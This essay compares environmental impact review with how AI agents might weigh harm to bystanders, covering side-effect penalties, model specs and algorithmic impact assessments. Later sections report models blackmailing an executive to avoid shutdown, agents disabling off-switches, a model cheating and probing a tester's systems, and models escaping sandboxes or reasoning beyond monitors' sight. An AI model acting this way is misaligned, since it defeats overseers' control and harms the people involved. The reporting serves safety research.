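In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubted that more procedure makes government more legitimate and harder for special interests to capture, as lawyers tend to assume. He argued that people judge a government largely by what it gets done, and that well-organised interests are usually best at using hearings, comments and lawsuits. Each added step also makes it harder for an agency to do anything, including protecting the public. Bagley wanted lawyers to ask what a procedure achieves before they defend it.

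J.B. Ruhl and James Salzman applied a similar argument to climate change in *The Greens' Dilemma* (2023). Environmentalists of the 1970s wanted laws that could slow down dams and highways. Cutting emissions now requires many wind farms, solar farms and power lines, which the same laws also slow down. Michael Gerrard, another environmental lawyer, wrote that "society has run out of time to save everything we want to save".

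Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects that completed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and found that opponents had sued over 28% of them. The rate was 64% for solar farms, 50% for pipelines, 38% for wind farms and 31% for power lines. Ruple and Race's estimate of one lawsuit per 450 NEPA decisions is consistent with these rates, because nearly all of those decisions were exclusions for minor acts.

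New highways were sued less often (26%) but had much longer reviews, averaging 9.6 years, compared with 2.4 for solar. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private energy developers lose money while they wait, so they finish the study and risk a lawsuit. Highway agencies spend public money and can keep revising until the study seems safe from legal challenge. If so, the threat of lawsuits that makes officials careful also causes much of the delay.

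That threat can also lead agencies to take the most care over the wrong projects. Bennon and Wilson cite a survey of how Forest Service officials decided whether a project needed a full statement. The officials often ranked the likely environmental impact below the likelihood of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention. A harmful project that nobody has noticed might therefore get less study than a less harmful one that neighbours oppose.

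### A hundred million pounds for bats

Britain's best-known example is a shelter for bats on HS2, the high-speed railway from London to Birmingham. The line runs beside Sheephouse Wood in Buckinghamshire, home to Bechstein's bats, which are rare in Britain. HS2 is covering the track with a barrier about a kilometre long to keep them from flying into trains. In November 2024 HS2's chair, Jon Thompson, said the barrier would cost more than £100 million and that there was no evidence that high-speed trains harmed bats.

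News reports put the colony at about 300 bats, so the shelter costs over £300,000 per bat. It should also protect later generations, but nobody knows how many bats would have died without it. If land costs £25,000 a hectare, the same money would buy 4,000 hectares for wildlife.

The example is weaker as evidence against impact studies because the legal pressure came mainly from a strict ban on harming protected species, which Britain had adopted under the Habitats Directive. Natural England, the government's wildlife adviser, said that it had not required this structure and that HS2's own ecologists had identified the need for protection. The shelter is also only about 0.2% of the cost of a railway priced at around £50 billion, so it can't explain why HS2 is so late and expensive. The example does show that a builder facing a strict ban may spend a huge sum on one site when the money could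 have helped far more animals elsewhere.

### The defence of review

David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks the critics have picked unusual cases. For *Permitting Reform's False Choice* (2024), he examined wind and solar projects built across the United States between 2010 and 2021. Fewer than 5% needed a full environmental review or an individually tailored permit, as he wrote in Utility Dive. About 95% of solar capacity is on private land, according to Zapatka and Landau, and most of it needs no federal decision. Bennon and Wilson's 64% therefore applies to a small group of mostly large projects.

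*Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a paper from the research group Resources for the Future, cites earlier findings that renewable projects get through review faster than the average project, and that much of their development time is spent outside review. In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (2025), Adelman, Engels and colleagues attribute delays to tight budgets, too few experts, outdated technology and inconsistent policies between offices. They also point to a growing patchwork of state and local rules, which changes to NEPA wouldn't affect.

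Adelman counted only built projects, so the data don't show when federal review led a developer to give up, or to choose a worse site on private land to avoid it. Delays to a small share of projects can also hold up a lot of electricity. One long power line may serve dozens of solar farms that need no federal study themselves, and the review of a line takes nearly four years on average. The Breakthrough Institute's *NEPA Nightmares* estimates that the most contentious lawsuits delayed clean energy projects by an average of just under four years, though that figure is little guide to the delays from other suits.

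The dispute over staffing is partly about the same problem, because an agency that writes 600-page studies needs more staff than one that writes 60-page studies. But tighter deadlines won't give agencies more biologists. The critics are probably right about long power lines and highways, and Adelman is probably right about the typical wind or solar farm.

### Harm from doing nothing

In principle, the "no action" alternative in a NEPA study covers the harm of leaving things as they are. But an agency has to write a study only when it proposes to act, so an agency that lets a problem continue usually doesn't have to write one.

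An agency's inaction is also much harder to sue over. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservation groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to keep off-road vehicles from damaging land that might become protected wilderness. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts can compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires, so the suit failed and the bias towards inaction hurt the land.

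Delaying a project can also harm bystanders. Suppose a 200-megawatt solar farm would run at 25% of its capacity on average, producing 438,000 megawatt-hours a year. If that replaced gas power emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, each year of delay would add about 175,000 tonnes of emissions. The review has a chapter on the tortoises at the site, but nobody at the hearing represents the people and animals harmed by those emissions. A year's delay could still be worthwhile if it moved the panels off the tortoises' best habitat. Delaying an oil pipeline might even help the climate.

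Some of the late reviews on the council's list were for projects meant to help nature or prevent disasters. Several were for wetland mitigation banks, although the banks' sponsors caused part of the delay. The Forest Service was late in reviewing several projects to reduce wildfire risk. Fires in 2024 affected the site of another late project, Upper Mores, and staff had to redo part of the scoping.

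A modest bias against acting makes sense where the harm would be permanent. If a solar farm might drive a species of toad extinct, for example, people can wait and build it later. But delay can also do lasting harm, because the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air for centuries.

### Whose neighbours get a say

Review gives power to people with the time and money to use it. Bennon and Wilson describe a study by Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow of the cost of American interstate highways between 1956 and 1993. Spending per mile, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled, although the price of labour and materials hardly changed. Local incomes and house prices statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise, and the link with income appeared only after 1970. Later roads also had more bends and more structures such as bridges.

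Brooks and Liscow attribute the extra spending to "citizen voice", meaning that residents had become better able to demand changes and richer residents demanded more expensive ones. NEPA was only one of several new ways for residents to demand changes. Some of the extra money bought real benefits, such as a quieter neighbourhood, but taxpayers paid for them, and moving a road away from a rich suburb means building it somewhere else.

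Cape Wind would have put 130 wind turbines in Nantucket Sound, off the coast of Massachusetts. Opponents spent more than a decade fighting it through reviews and in court, with funding from William Koch, a billionaire who owned a house on the sound. The developer won most of the cases, but its electricity buyers cancelled their contracts after it missed a financing deadline, and it abandoned the project in 2017. The opponents raised concerns about birds as well as the view. People who breathed the smoke from mainland power stations took less part in the fight.

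Poorer groups use the same rights, as the Lower Elwha Klallam did when they intervened in the licensing of the dam. If Congress removes those rights, rich neighbours can still hire lobbyists or call a senator, so their advantage could grow. Paying for lawyers and experts for people who can't afford them would be fairer, but it wouldn't speed up reviews.

### Fitting the review to the harm

Agencies can reduce these costs by matching the depth of a review to the size of the likely harm, and American agencies already largely do. Zapatka and Landau found that 91% of some 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions, the briefest kind, and that larger solar projects tended to get fuller study. So a reform that speeds up only the longer reviews will affect few decisions, though those few include the most important ones.

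Exclusions can go too far. Adelman and colleagues cite a study by Mark Capone and John Ruple of oil and gas wells that Congress had allowed agencies to exclude from fuller analysis. These wells did significantly more environmental damage than wells that received it, partly because officials approved them one by one and companies built more roads and drilling pads than they needed. The study is some of the best evidence that review itself reduces harm, although the two groups of wells may have differed in other ways.

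Plan-level review deals with that problem by studying a whole region or programme first, so that each project's study covers only what is particular to its site. In Zapatka and Landau's data on low-carbon energy, a full statement that built on a regional one took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for an ordinary one. The regional statement took 914 days. On those figures, it saves time overall once two projects have used it. The samples are small, and agencies may use the method for easier projects.

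A regional study can also add up losses that look trivial separately, such as the damage from thousands of sea walls on turtle beaches. It can steer builders away from the worst sites before they buy land. But it goes out of date. Under the 2023 amendments, agencies could rely on one for five years before they had to check that it was still valid.

England has pooled the remedies as well as the studies. Its housebuilders had faced a problem like the Dutch one with nitrogen. From 2019, Natural England advised more and more councils not to approve homes that would add nutrients to polluted protected rivers and wetlands unless the builder cancelled out the addition. Builders had to find a separate offset for each estate, even though farms and sewage works caused most of the pollution.

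The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets Natural England write an "environmental delivery plan" for a particular kind of harm across an area. Builders pay a levy, Natural England spends it on the work in the plan, and the payment replaces the builders' own duties for that harm. Ministers may approve a plan only if the work is likely to materially outweigh the damage to each protected feature. They tightened that test in July 2025, after the Office for Environmental Protection, the official watchdog, warned that the bill would weaken environmental law.

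Pooling can save small builders a lot of surveying. But it shares the weaknesses of the Australian offset funds, such as a charge that may be too low. Natural England also has to judge the plans it writes and runs.

The levy works best for nutrients, because a kilogram of phosphorus does much the same harm whichever estate it comes from, and a wetland upstream can remove it. It works much less well for Bechstein's bats, which roost in holes in old trees, because Natural England can't buy a century-old wood where none exists.

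## How could an AI agent weigh harm to bystanders when it plans?

A federal agency may take two years or more to study the harm from one large project. An AI agent could write an estimate for each plan in minutes, so delay would be a much weaker objection to review. But an agent, like an agency, can still go ahead with a plan after correctly estimating its harm.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which a company sends to find a cheap warehouse site, comes up with three plans. Plan A drains the wet meadow, where lapwings nest, and exposes the village downstream to floods. Plan B builds only on the meadow's dry edge. Plan C clears an old factory yard, which costs much more. The table shows each plan's value to the company and the loss to the birds and villagers on the same scale.

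| Plan | Task value | Bystander loss | Value minus half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drain the meadow | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| B: use the dry edge | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| C: clear the factory yard | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the agent only has to report the loss, as agencies do under NEPA, it picks A. If it has to subtract half the loss, it picks B. It would also pick B at any other weight between about 0.17 and 1.5, so the exact weight hardly matters in this case. A cap that forbids any loss above 1 leaves only C, which gives the company 3 fewer units of value than B and spares the bystanders 2 units of loss.

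If the agent can pay 0.5 to restore a marsh elsewhere, and the rules credit the new marsh with cancelling A's whole loss, plan A scores 9.5 and passes the cap, so it wins under either rule. If the restoration then delivers only a third of the promised gain, the real loss is 5.3, and the agent has drained the meadow because of a bad forecast. Under the half-loss penalty, the restoration would have to deliver at least five-eighths of the promised gain for A to be as good a choice as B.

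The penalty also fails if the agent underestimates the loss, so the source of the loss figures matters a great deal. An agent that put A's loss at 3 instead of 8 would pick A again, and American agencies that judged their own projects mostly erred in that direction.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers worked on this problem for years before language-model agents were common. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, pointed out that an objective covering one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. No designer can list everything the agent must not damage, so researchers looked for an impact measure, a general penalty for changing the world beyond what the task requires.

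Most of them used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a score that the designer sets. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general form of the penalty as:

total reward = task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline)

The number β sets how much the penalty counts. With a suitable β, a robot crossing a room walks around a vase, because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few seconds saved. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

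Some earlier methods penalised an agent for making it impossible to get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase brought the maximum penalty, so the agent could break ninety-nine more without any further penalty. Krakovna's team instead measured "relative reachability", or how much harder it has become, on average, for the agent to reach each possible state. They tested it in a gridworld, a very simple computer game on a grid of squares, where a box blocked the agent's way. Under the older measure, the agent took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently. Under relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still be moved.

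Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalised the idea. Their method, AUP for short, gives the agent a set of extra "auxiliary" goals that it never has to pursue. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

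Here s is the agent's situation, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the ordinary task reward, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i from then on. Scale is usually the sum of the Q values after doing nothing, and λ has the same role as β.

For example, suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 to the agent if it does nothing. An action that changes these values to 4 and 12 has a penalty of 6 + 2 = 8. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.4. Multiplying that by λ, which was 0.67 in the experiments, reduces the agent's reward by about 0.27. If the task's reward is 1, the action is still worth taking, unless an action with a smaller penalty earns nearly as much reward.

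Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. Turner's team generated 30 for most runs and found that as few as five were enough. They argue that this works because most goals depend on many of the same things. If a box gets stuck in a corner, the agent can no longer achieve any goal that needs the box elsewhere, probably including the one the designer intended.

One experiment tested agents in five gridworlds. An ordinary agent failed three of the tests by pushing the box into the corner, bumping into a person and disabling its own off-switch. An agent using relative reachability passed three, and one using AUP passed all five. But that AUP agent had a perfect model of its environment, and a version that had to learn without one still disabled the off-switch.

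### Compared with what?

Environmental regulators need a baseline to calculate an offset, and designers of AI agents also need one to measure an agent's impact. The choice of baseline caused much of the odd behaviour in these experiments.

An obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna's team tested this baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent only had to walk to a goal square. With either relative reachability or AUP, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. England's net gain rule also compares a site with its earlier condition, which works reasonably well for a single building plot. But an agent that can interfere with everything within its reach would have a reason to stop other people from changing anything.

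Designers can instead compare the actual world with one in which the agent never acted, much like the "no action" alternative in a NEPA study. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. It lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counted as a deviation and the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. By the same logic, an agent that had saved a meadow from drainage might have a reason to drain it afterwards.

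Turner's team solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. This penalizes the agent only once for each change, and the agent gains nothing by reversing a good one. Relative reachability also passed the vase and sushi tests once Krakovna's team adopted a version of this "stepwise" baseline.

Comparing an action with doing nothing also has a flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the agent driving it does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee over the seats would therefore count as harmless, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same problem could arise for an agent that operated a dam's gates. If leaving the gates alone would flood the valley, a plan that killed most of the fish might look harmless. The designers would need to define a sensible default, such as the dam's normal schedule, and a default for one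 task may be useless for another.

Slow harms are also easy to miss. The planning agents in the AUP experiments looked nine steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing outcomes at one fixed moment leaves out everything that happens later. An agent would need a much longer forecast to detect that a lapwing population will shrink for ten years after the drains go in.

The off-switch test exposed another trade-off. If a measure penalises only losses of ability, an agent can disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on makes it more able to do things. AUP penalises gains as well, which fixed the problem in the gridworld but also discourages improvements. An agent that restored a marsh might be penalised for changing the world so much.

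### From grids to larger worlds

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a million possible states has a trillion pairs. AUP takes less computation because it needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a harder game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single auxiliary goal, learned without human labels, the agent avoided many side effects and still did its task.

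SafeLife is still far simpler than the market for warehouse sites. This May, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) listed three limitations of AUP. The agent has to work out the best it could do on each auxiliary goal, designers have no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and the method provides no guarantee about how often the agent will still act unsafely.

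Choosing λ or β is probably harder than the published scores suggest. Krakovna's team tried eight values of β for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the one that did best on a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Someone releasing an agent into the world has no such score to tune against. The agent will still cause harm if the value is too low, and it won't do its task if the value is too high. In Turner's gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal.

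### Counting what others lose

These measures also track only what the agent can still do, a limitation that matters more for bystanders. Bumping into the person in the gridworld changed the agent's later options, so AUP discouraged it. Killing a nest of lapwings might leave a warehouse-buying agent with the same options as before, in which case AUP would not discourage it.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by rewarding an agent both for its task and for how well others can expect to do afterwards, including whether they can still carry out their own plans. The designer has to supply a set of possibilities for what the others want, but doesn't need to know exactly what they want. The warehouse agent would then lose reward when the village's flood risk rose, even though the flood would not hinder the agent. A follow-up, *Being Considerate as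 a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), applied the idea to people who hold different values.

This seems closer to what environmental law tries to do, and it has a similar difficulty. Somebody must decide who counts, what is good for them and how much it matters. That is fairly easy for villagers, who can say that they don't want floods. Deciding how many lapwing nests would justify delaying a warehouse by a month is a moral judgment. If the designer leaves the birds off the list, the agent will give them no weight.

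An agent could guess at another creature's welfare by imagining itself in that creature's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) explored this approach and acknowledged its assumption that the agent's own rewards are a fair guide to another's. An agent rewarded for closing property deals would learn little about the welfare of lapwings that way. The paper sensibly presented its approach as a complement to impact measures. AUP needs no knowledge of bystanders, but it overlooks harm that doesn't affect the agent's own options. A considerate agent can take that harm into account only if somebody has told it whom to consider.

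### What developers tell their models

Today's agents mostly run on language models, which already contain a lot of information about what drainage does to wading birds and villages. Developers have less need to teach the models what harm is than to decide how much weight it should get. They set that weight partly by publishing long documents about how the model should behave and using them in training.

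*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the AI company Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. It distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow, from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. For instance, when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The document also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. The harms Claude should consider include harm to non-human beings, such as the lapwings.

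The document has no equivalent of "half the loss". It generally favors judgment over rules because rules fail in unforeseen situations, though it acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. A few absolute prohibitions work like the cap in the example. The document also asks Claude not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked to, but presents this as a guide to judgment. It gives no guidance that definite for moderate losses like the one in plan B, and most decisions about bystanders probably involve losses of that kind.

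OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists minimising harm among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". The phrase could cover animals as well as people.

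The revision also changed who can switch off one of these protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can explicitly override. Mowshowitz also passes on an AI model's view that this makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The Model Spec's red lines haven't changed, so users still can't waive the gravest harms.

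For smaller harms, though, this arrangement lets the wrong party grant the waiver. The villagers are harmed if the meadow is lost, but the warehouse company decides whether the agent should consider that harm. The official who offered to waive the fish-passage rule on the Elwha was at least supposed to represent the public.

Two other new provisions would fit well in an environmental statute. One forbids the model to get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, much as European judges stopped Madrid from splitting up its ring road project. The other is a root-level rule that requires the model to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Without that rule, an agent might buy the meadow and drain it because it mistook a real purchase for an exercise.

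Both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short of what these documents describe. Askell and colleagues write that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Tests of harm to people who are not users

A few tests show how language models treat bystanders. In *What Do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues asked language models thousands of questions and had other models judge whether each answer made harm to animals more or less likely. They found clear differences between models and between kinds of animal. The test covers only what a model writes, so it can't show which site an agent would buy.

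In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study for Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested how 16 AI models acted when given free use of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair, some in most of their runs. Telling them not to harm people or exploit personal information made this less common but did not stop it. Newer models have replaced these, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. Still, the experiment showed that an agent can break a written rule protecting an outsider when the rule conflicts with its goal.

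Accidents provide some evidence too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible. AISI reported that the model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside company's service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models.

None of this measures the ordinary case, in which an agent has a harmless task and one way of doing it hurts somebody. The gridworlds with the box and the vase did measure that, on a small scale. A modern version could give an agent hundreds of tasks like the warehouse search, each with a plan like A and a plan like B, and count how often it gave up a little value to spare an outsider. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether an agent's behaviour resembles the half-loss penalty or plain reporting.

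### Stopping to ask

A safeguard that takes less work is for the agent to pause before it does anything it can't undo. Reading about the meadow harms nobody, and even an offer to buy it may be easy to withdraw. Once the diggers arrive, the agent can use only the later steps of the mitigation hierarchy. Askell and colleagues advise special caution before destructive actions, and think this is usually when asking a human is most worth the delay.

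As a rough example, suppose asking causes the company a delay that counts as a loss of 0.1 units, and there is a 5% chance that the answer will stop plan A and prevent a loss of 8. Asking then prevents an expected loss of 0.4, which is more than the delay, so the agent should ask. If plan A's possible loss were only 1, asking would prevent an expected loss of 0.05, which wouldn't justify the delay. The constitution lists checking in more often than necessary on simple tasks as a fault, and people who get too many requests for approval may well stop reading them.

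It also matters whom the agent asks, because pausing to ask protects bystanders only if the person who answers has some reason to consider them. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that it described in September, follow rules that their users can customise and go through a separate check before they act. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) states that the purpose is to protect the user's information and keep important decisions in the user's hands. That is a good safeguard for the user, but a warehouse company asked whether to drain the meadow may simply say yes, as agencies nearly always did when they had finished their studies.

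### Can anyone trust the agent's own impact statement?

An agent could attach a short impact statement to each request for approval, listing the harm it expects and the alternatives it rejected. Overseers would want to know whether the statement reflects how the agent actually chose.

Until recently, overseers had a fairly good way to find out why an agent chose a plan. Many models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they act, and overseers can read it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had trouble shaping this text on request. An agent that picked plan A because it was cheap would probably have written that in its chain of thought, even if it gave a different reason in its official statement.

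Such checks are becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make them possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

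Evaluating three warehouse sites is probably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, although the two tasks are hard to compare. If so, a model could weigh the plans without leaving a trace, then write a statement that gives other reasons. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggle to keep that up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often it happens in normal use.

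Monitoring an agent's actions also has limits. AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one in six of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

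OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later stages of training can improve its control over what it writes. The researchers call these imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

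These results show that a clean-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence of honesty than it was a year ago, though they don't show that agents write false impact statements. An agent's description of its own motives in an impact statement is therefore weak evidence by itself. Its claims about the world are more useful because someone else can check them. If the agent writes that no lapwings nest on the site, for example, a birdwatcher or a second AI model with access to survey records can verify it.

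Omissions are harder to catch. A statement about the meadow could be entirely accurate and never mention the village. A second model might notice the gap, but if it had the same developer and training material, it could overlook the village for the same reason. Vague forecasts are also a problem. "Some disturbance to wildlife is possible" is as untestable as many of the forecasts Bisset audited in Britain. If the agent has to write "two of the 14 nests will fail", someone can check by counting the nests the following summer.

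## What have AI oversight rules borrowed from environmental law, and with what results?

Researchers and governments began adapting environmental review to software several years before AI agents could write their own impact statements. They were worried about programs that public agencies used to score people, for instance to predict who would commit a crime. The people being scored are bystanders who may not know the program exists.

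### An impact statement for an algorithm

In 2017 the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed that police forces write "algorithmic impact statements" before using software to predict crime. In a 2018 report for the AI Now Institute, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues extended the idea to all public agencies and named NEPA as one of their models. They thought NEPA had made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values but was far from solving environmental problems.

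Under their plan, before signing a contract for a new system, an agency would publish a description of it and an assessment of its possible harms, such as bias. The public would then comment, as it does on a draft impact statement. People affected by the system could challenge a poor assessment or a harm the agency had failed to fix. The agency would also have to let outside researchers examine the system once it was running. This goes further than NEPA, under which agencies seldom checked what happened after approval.

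Tying the review to the contract misses software that agencies don't buy. The data company Palantir gave its analysis platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the city council less likely to notice it. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted an assessment regardless of how an agency got the system. After the Palantir arrangement became public, the mayor's office declined to renew it. Publicity evidently can change a decision about software, though no assessment was involved here.

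Later writers disagreed about which part of environmental law to copy. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Sonia Katyal preferred California's environmental review law to NEPA. Unlike NEPA, California's law requires agencies to adopt feasible measures that would substantially reduce a project's significant harm. Under a similar rule, a company whose hiring software unfairly rejected older applicants would have to take feasible steps to reduce that harm.

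*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that an assessment's contents matter less than who can hold the developer to account. It points to the right to sue a federal agency that accepts a bad assessment. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) gives similar weight to agencies' duty to answer public comments, which opened up decisions that officials used to make in private. It adds that harm from software is harder to see than harm from construction. Someone who loses a house to a reservoir knows it, but someone refused a loan by a program can't see the similar refusals that would show a pattern.

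Whoever writes the assessment also has to choose what to measure. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that the parties to an assessment construct its "impacts" together, and that these can differ from the harm people actually suffer. For example, a welfare office might report its program's error rate, while a claimant whom the program wrongly cut off has gone three months without rent money. Wetland offset schemes made the same kind of mistake when they counted hectares and ignored what lived there.

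The hardest problem may be getting information. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, pointed out that only a system's developers know enough to assess it properly, so regulators need their willing cooperation. But a rule that depends on a company's good faith is weak when honesty would cost it money. Selbst suggested that regulators learn how companies develop software and ask for information at the points where the work already pauses.

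### Canada's questionnaire

Canada made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory in its national government through a directive that took effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. Before a department uses software to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them, it must fill in a long questionnaire and publish the result. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) describes the questionnaire as a checklist.

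The answers produce a score between 0 and 100%, which puts the system at one of four levels. The software may decide cases by itself at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, which cover scores above 50%. From level II upwards, a qualified expert, who may work for the government, must review the system.

A department with enough safeguards has its score reduced by 15%. A system that starts at 55% then drops from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This is much like a mitigated finding of no significant impact under NEPA, and it has the same weakness, since a safeguard that exists mainly on paper can still lower the score.

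The Canadian government had published only 18 assessments by 2024, when Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario released a register of about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried. The directive wouldn't have covered many of these tools, because they did not make decisions about anyone, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some departments were not complying.

New York City's experience with private companies was worse. A 2021 city law requires employers that use software to screen job applicants to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found only 18 audits among 391 employers. It couldn't determine how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. In December 2025 the state's comptroller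 reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's own auditors had found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

These figures are weak evidence of whether assessments change decisions, and nobody seems to have compared similar government systems with and without one. A Canadian department has to publish its assessment before the system goes into use. A department that abandoned a system after seeing a high score would have nothing to publish, so the directive's biggest successes could be invisible. Researchers studying environmental law have the same difficulty when builders quietly redraw a layout to avoid a wetland.

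### Article 27

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a similar duty. Article 27 applies to public bodies, to companies that provide public services, and to banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most of them must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system that the act classes as high-risk. The assessment must describe the groups of people the system is likely to affect, the harm it might do them, how staff will supervise it, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

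The organisation then sends the result to a national regulator. Article 27 doesn't require the regulator's approval or allow the regulator to refuse the system because the forecast is bad, so the duty resembles NEPA much more than the Habitats Directive. The act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but the article doesn't require it. The article also covers only effects on people. A planning authority that used AI to choose housing sites might have to consider applicants and neighbours, but not wildlife.

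Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. Even on the original timetable, the duty would have applied for only four months, too short a time to judge its effects.

### Risk reports on the most advanced models

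Frontier models, the most capable ones, fall under separate rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU has its own rules on "systemic" risks from general-purpose models.

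On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of requirements. The framework applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. A harm that is serious for one village or hospital would usually fall far below the Californian threshold, whereas damage to a single marsh can count as significant under NEPA.

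The developer also does most of the judging of whether its own models are safe. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group assessed the risks and recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw them. That gave the people with the strongest reason to release a model the main say over whether it was safe. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

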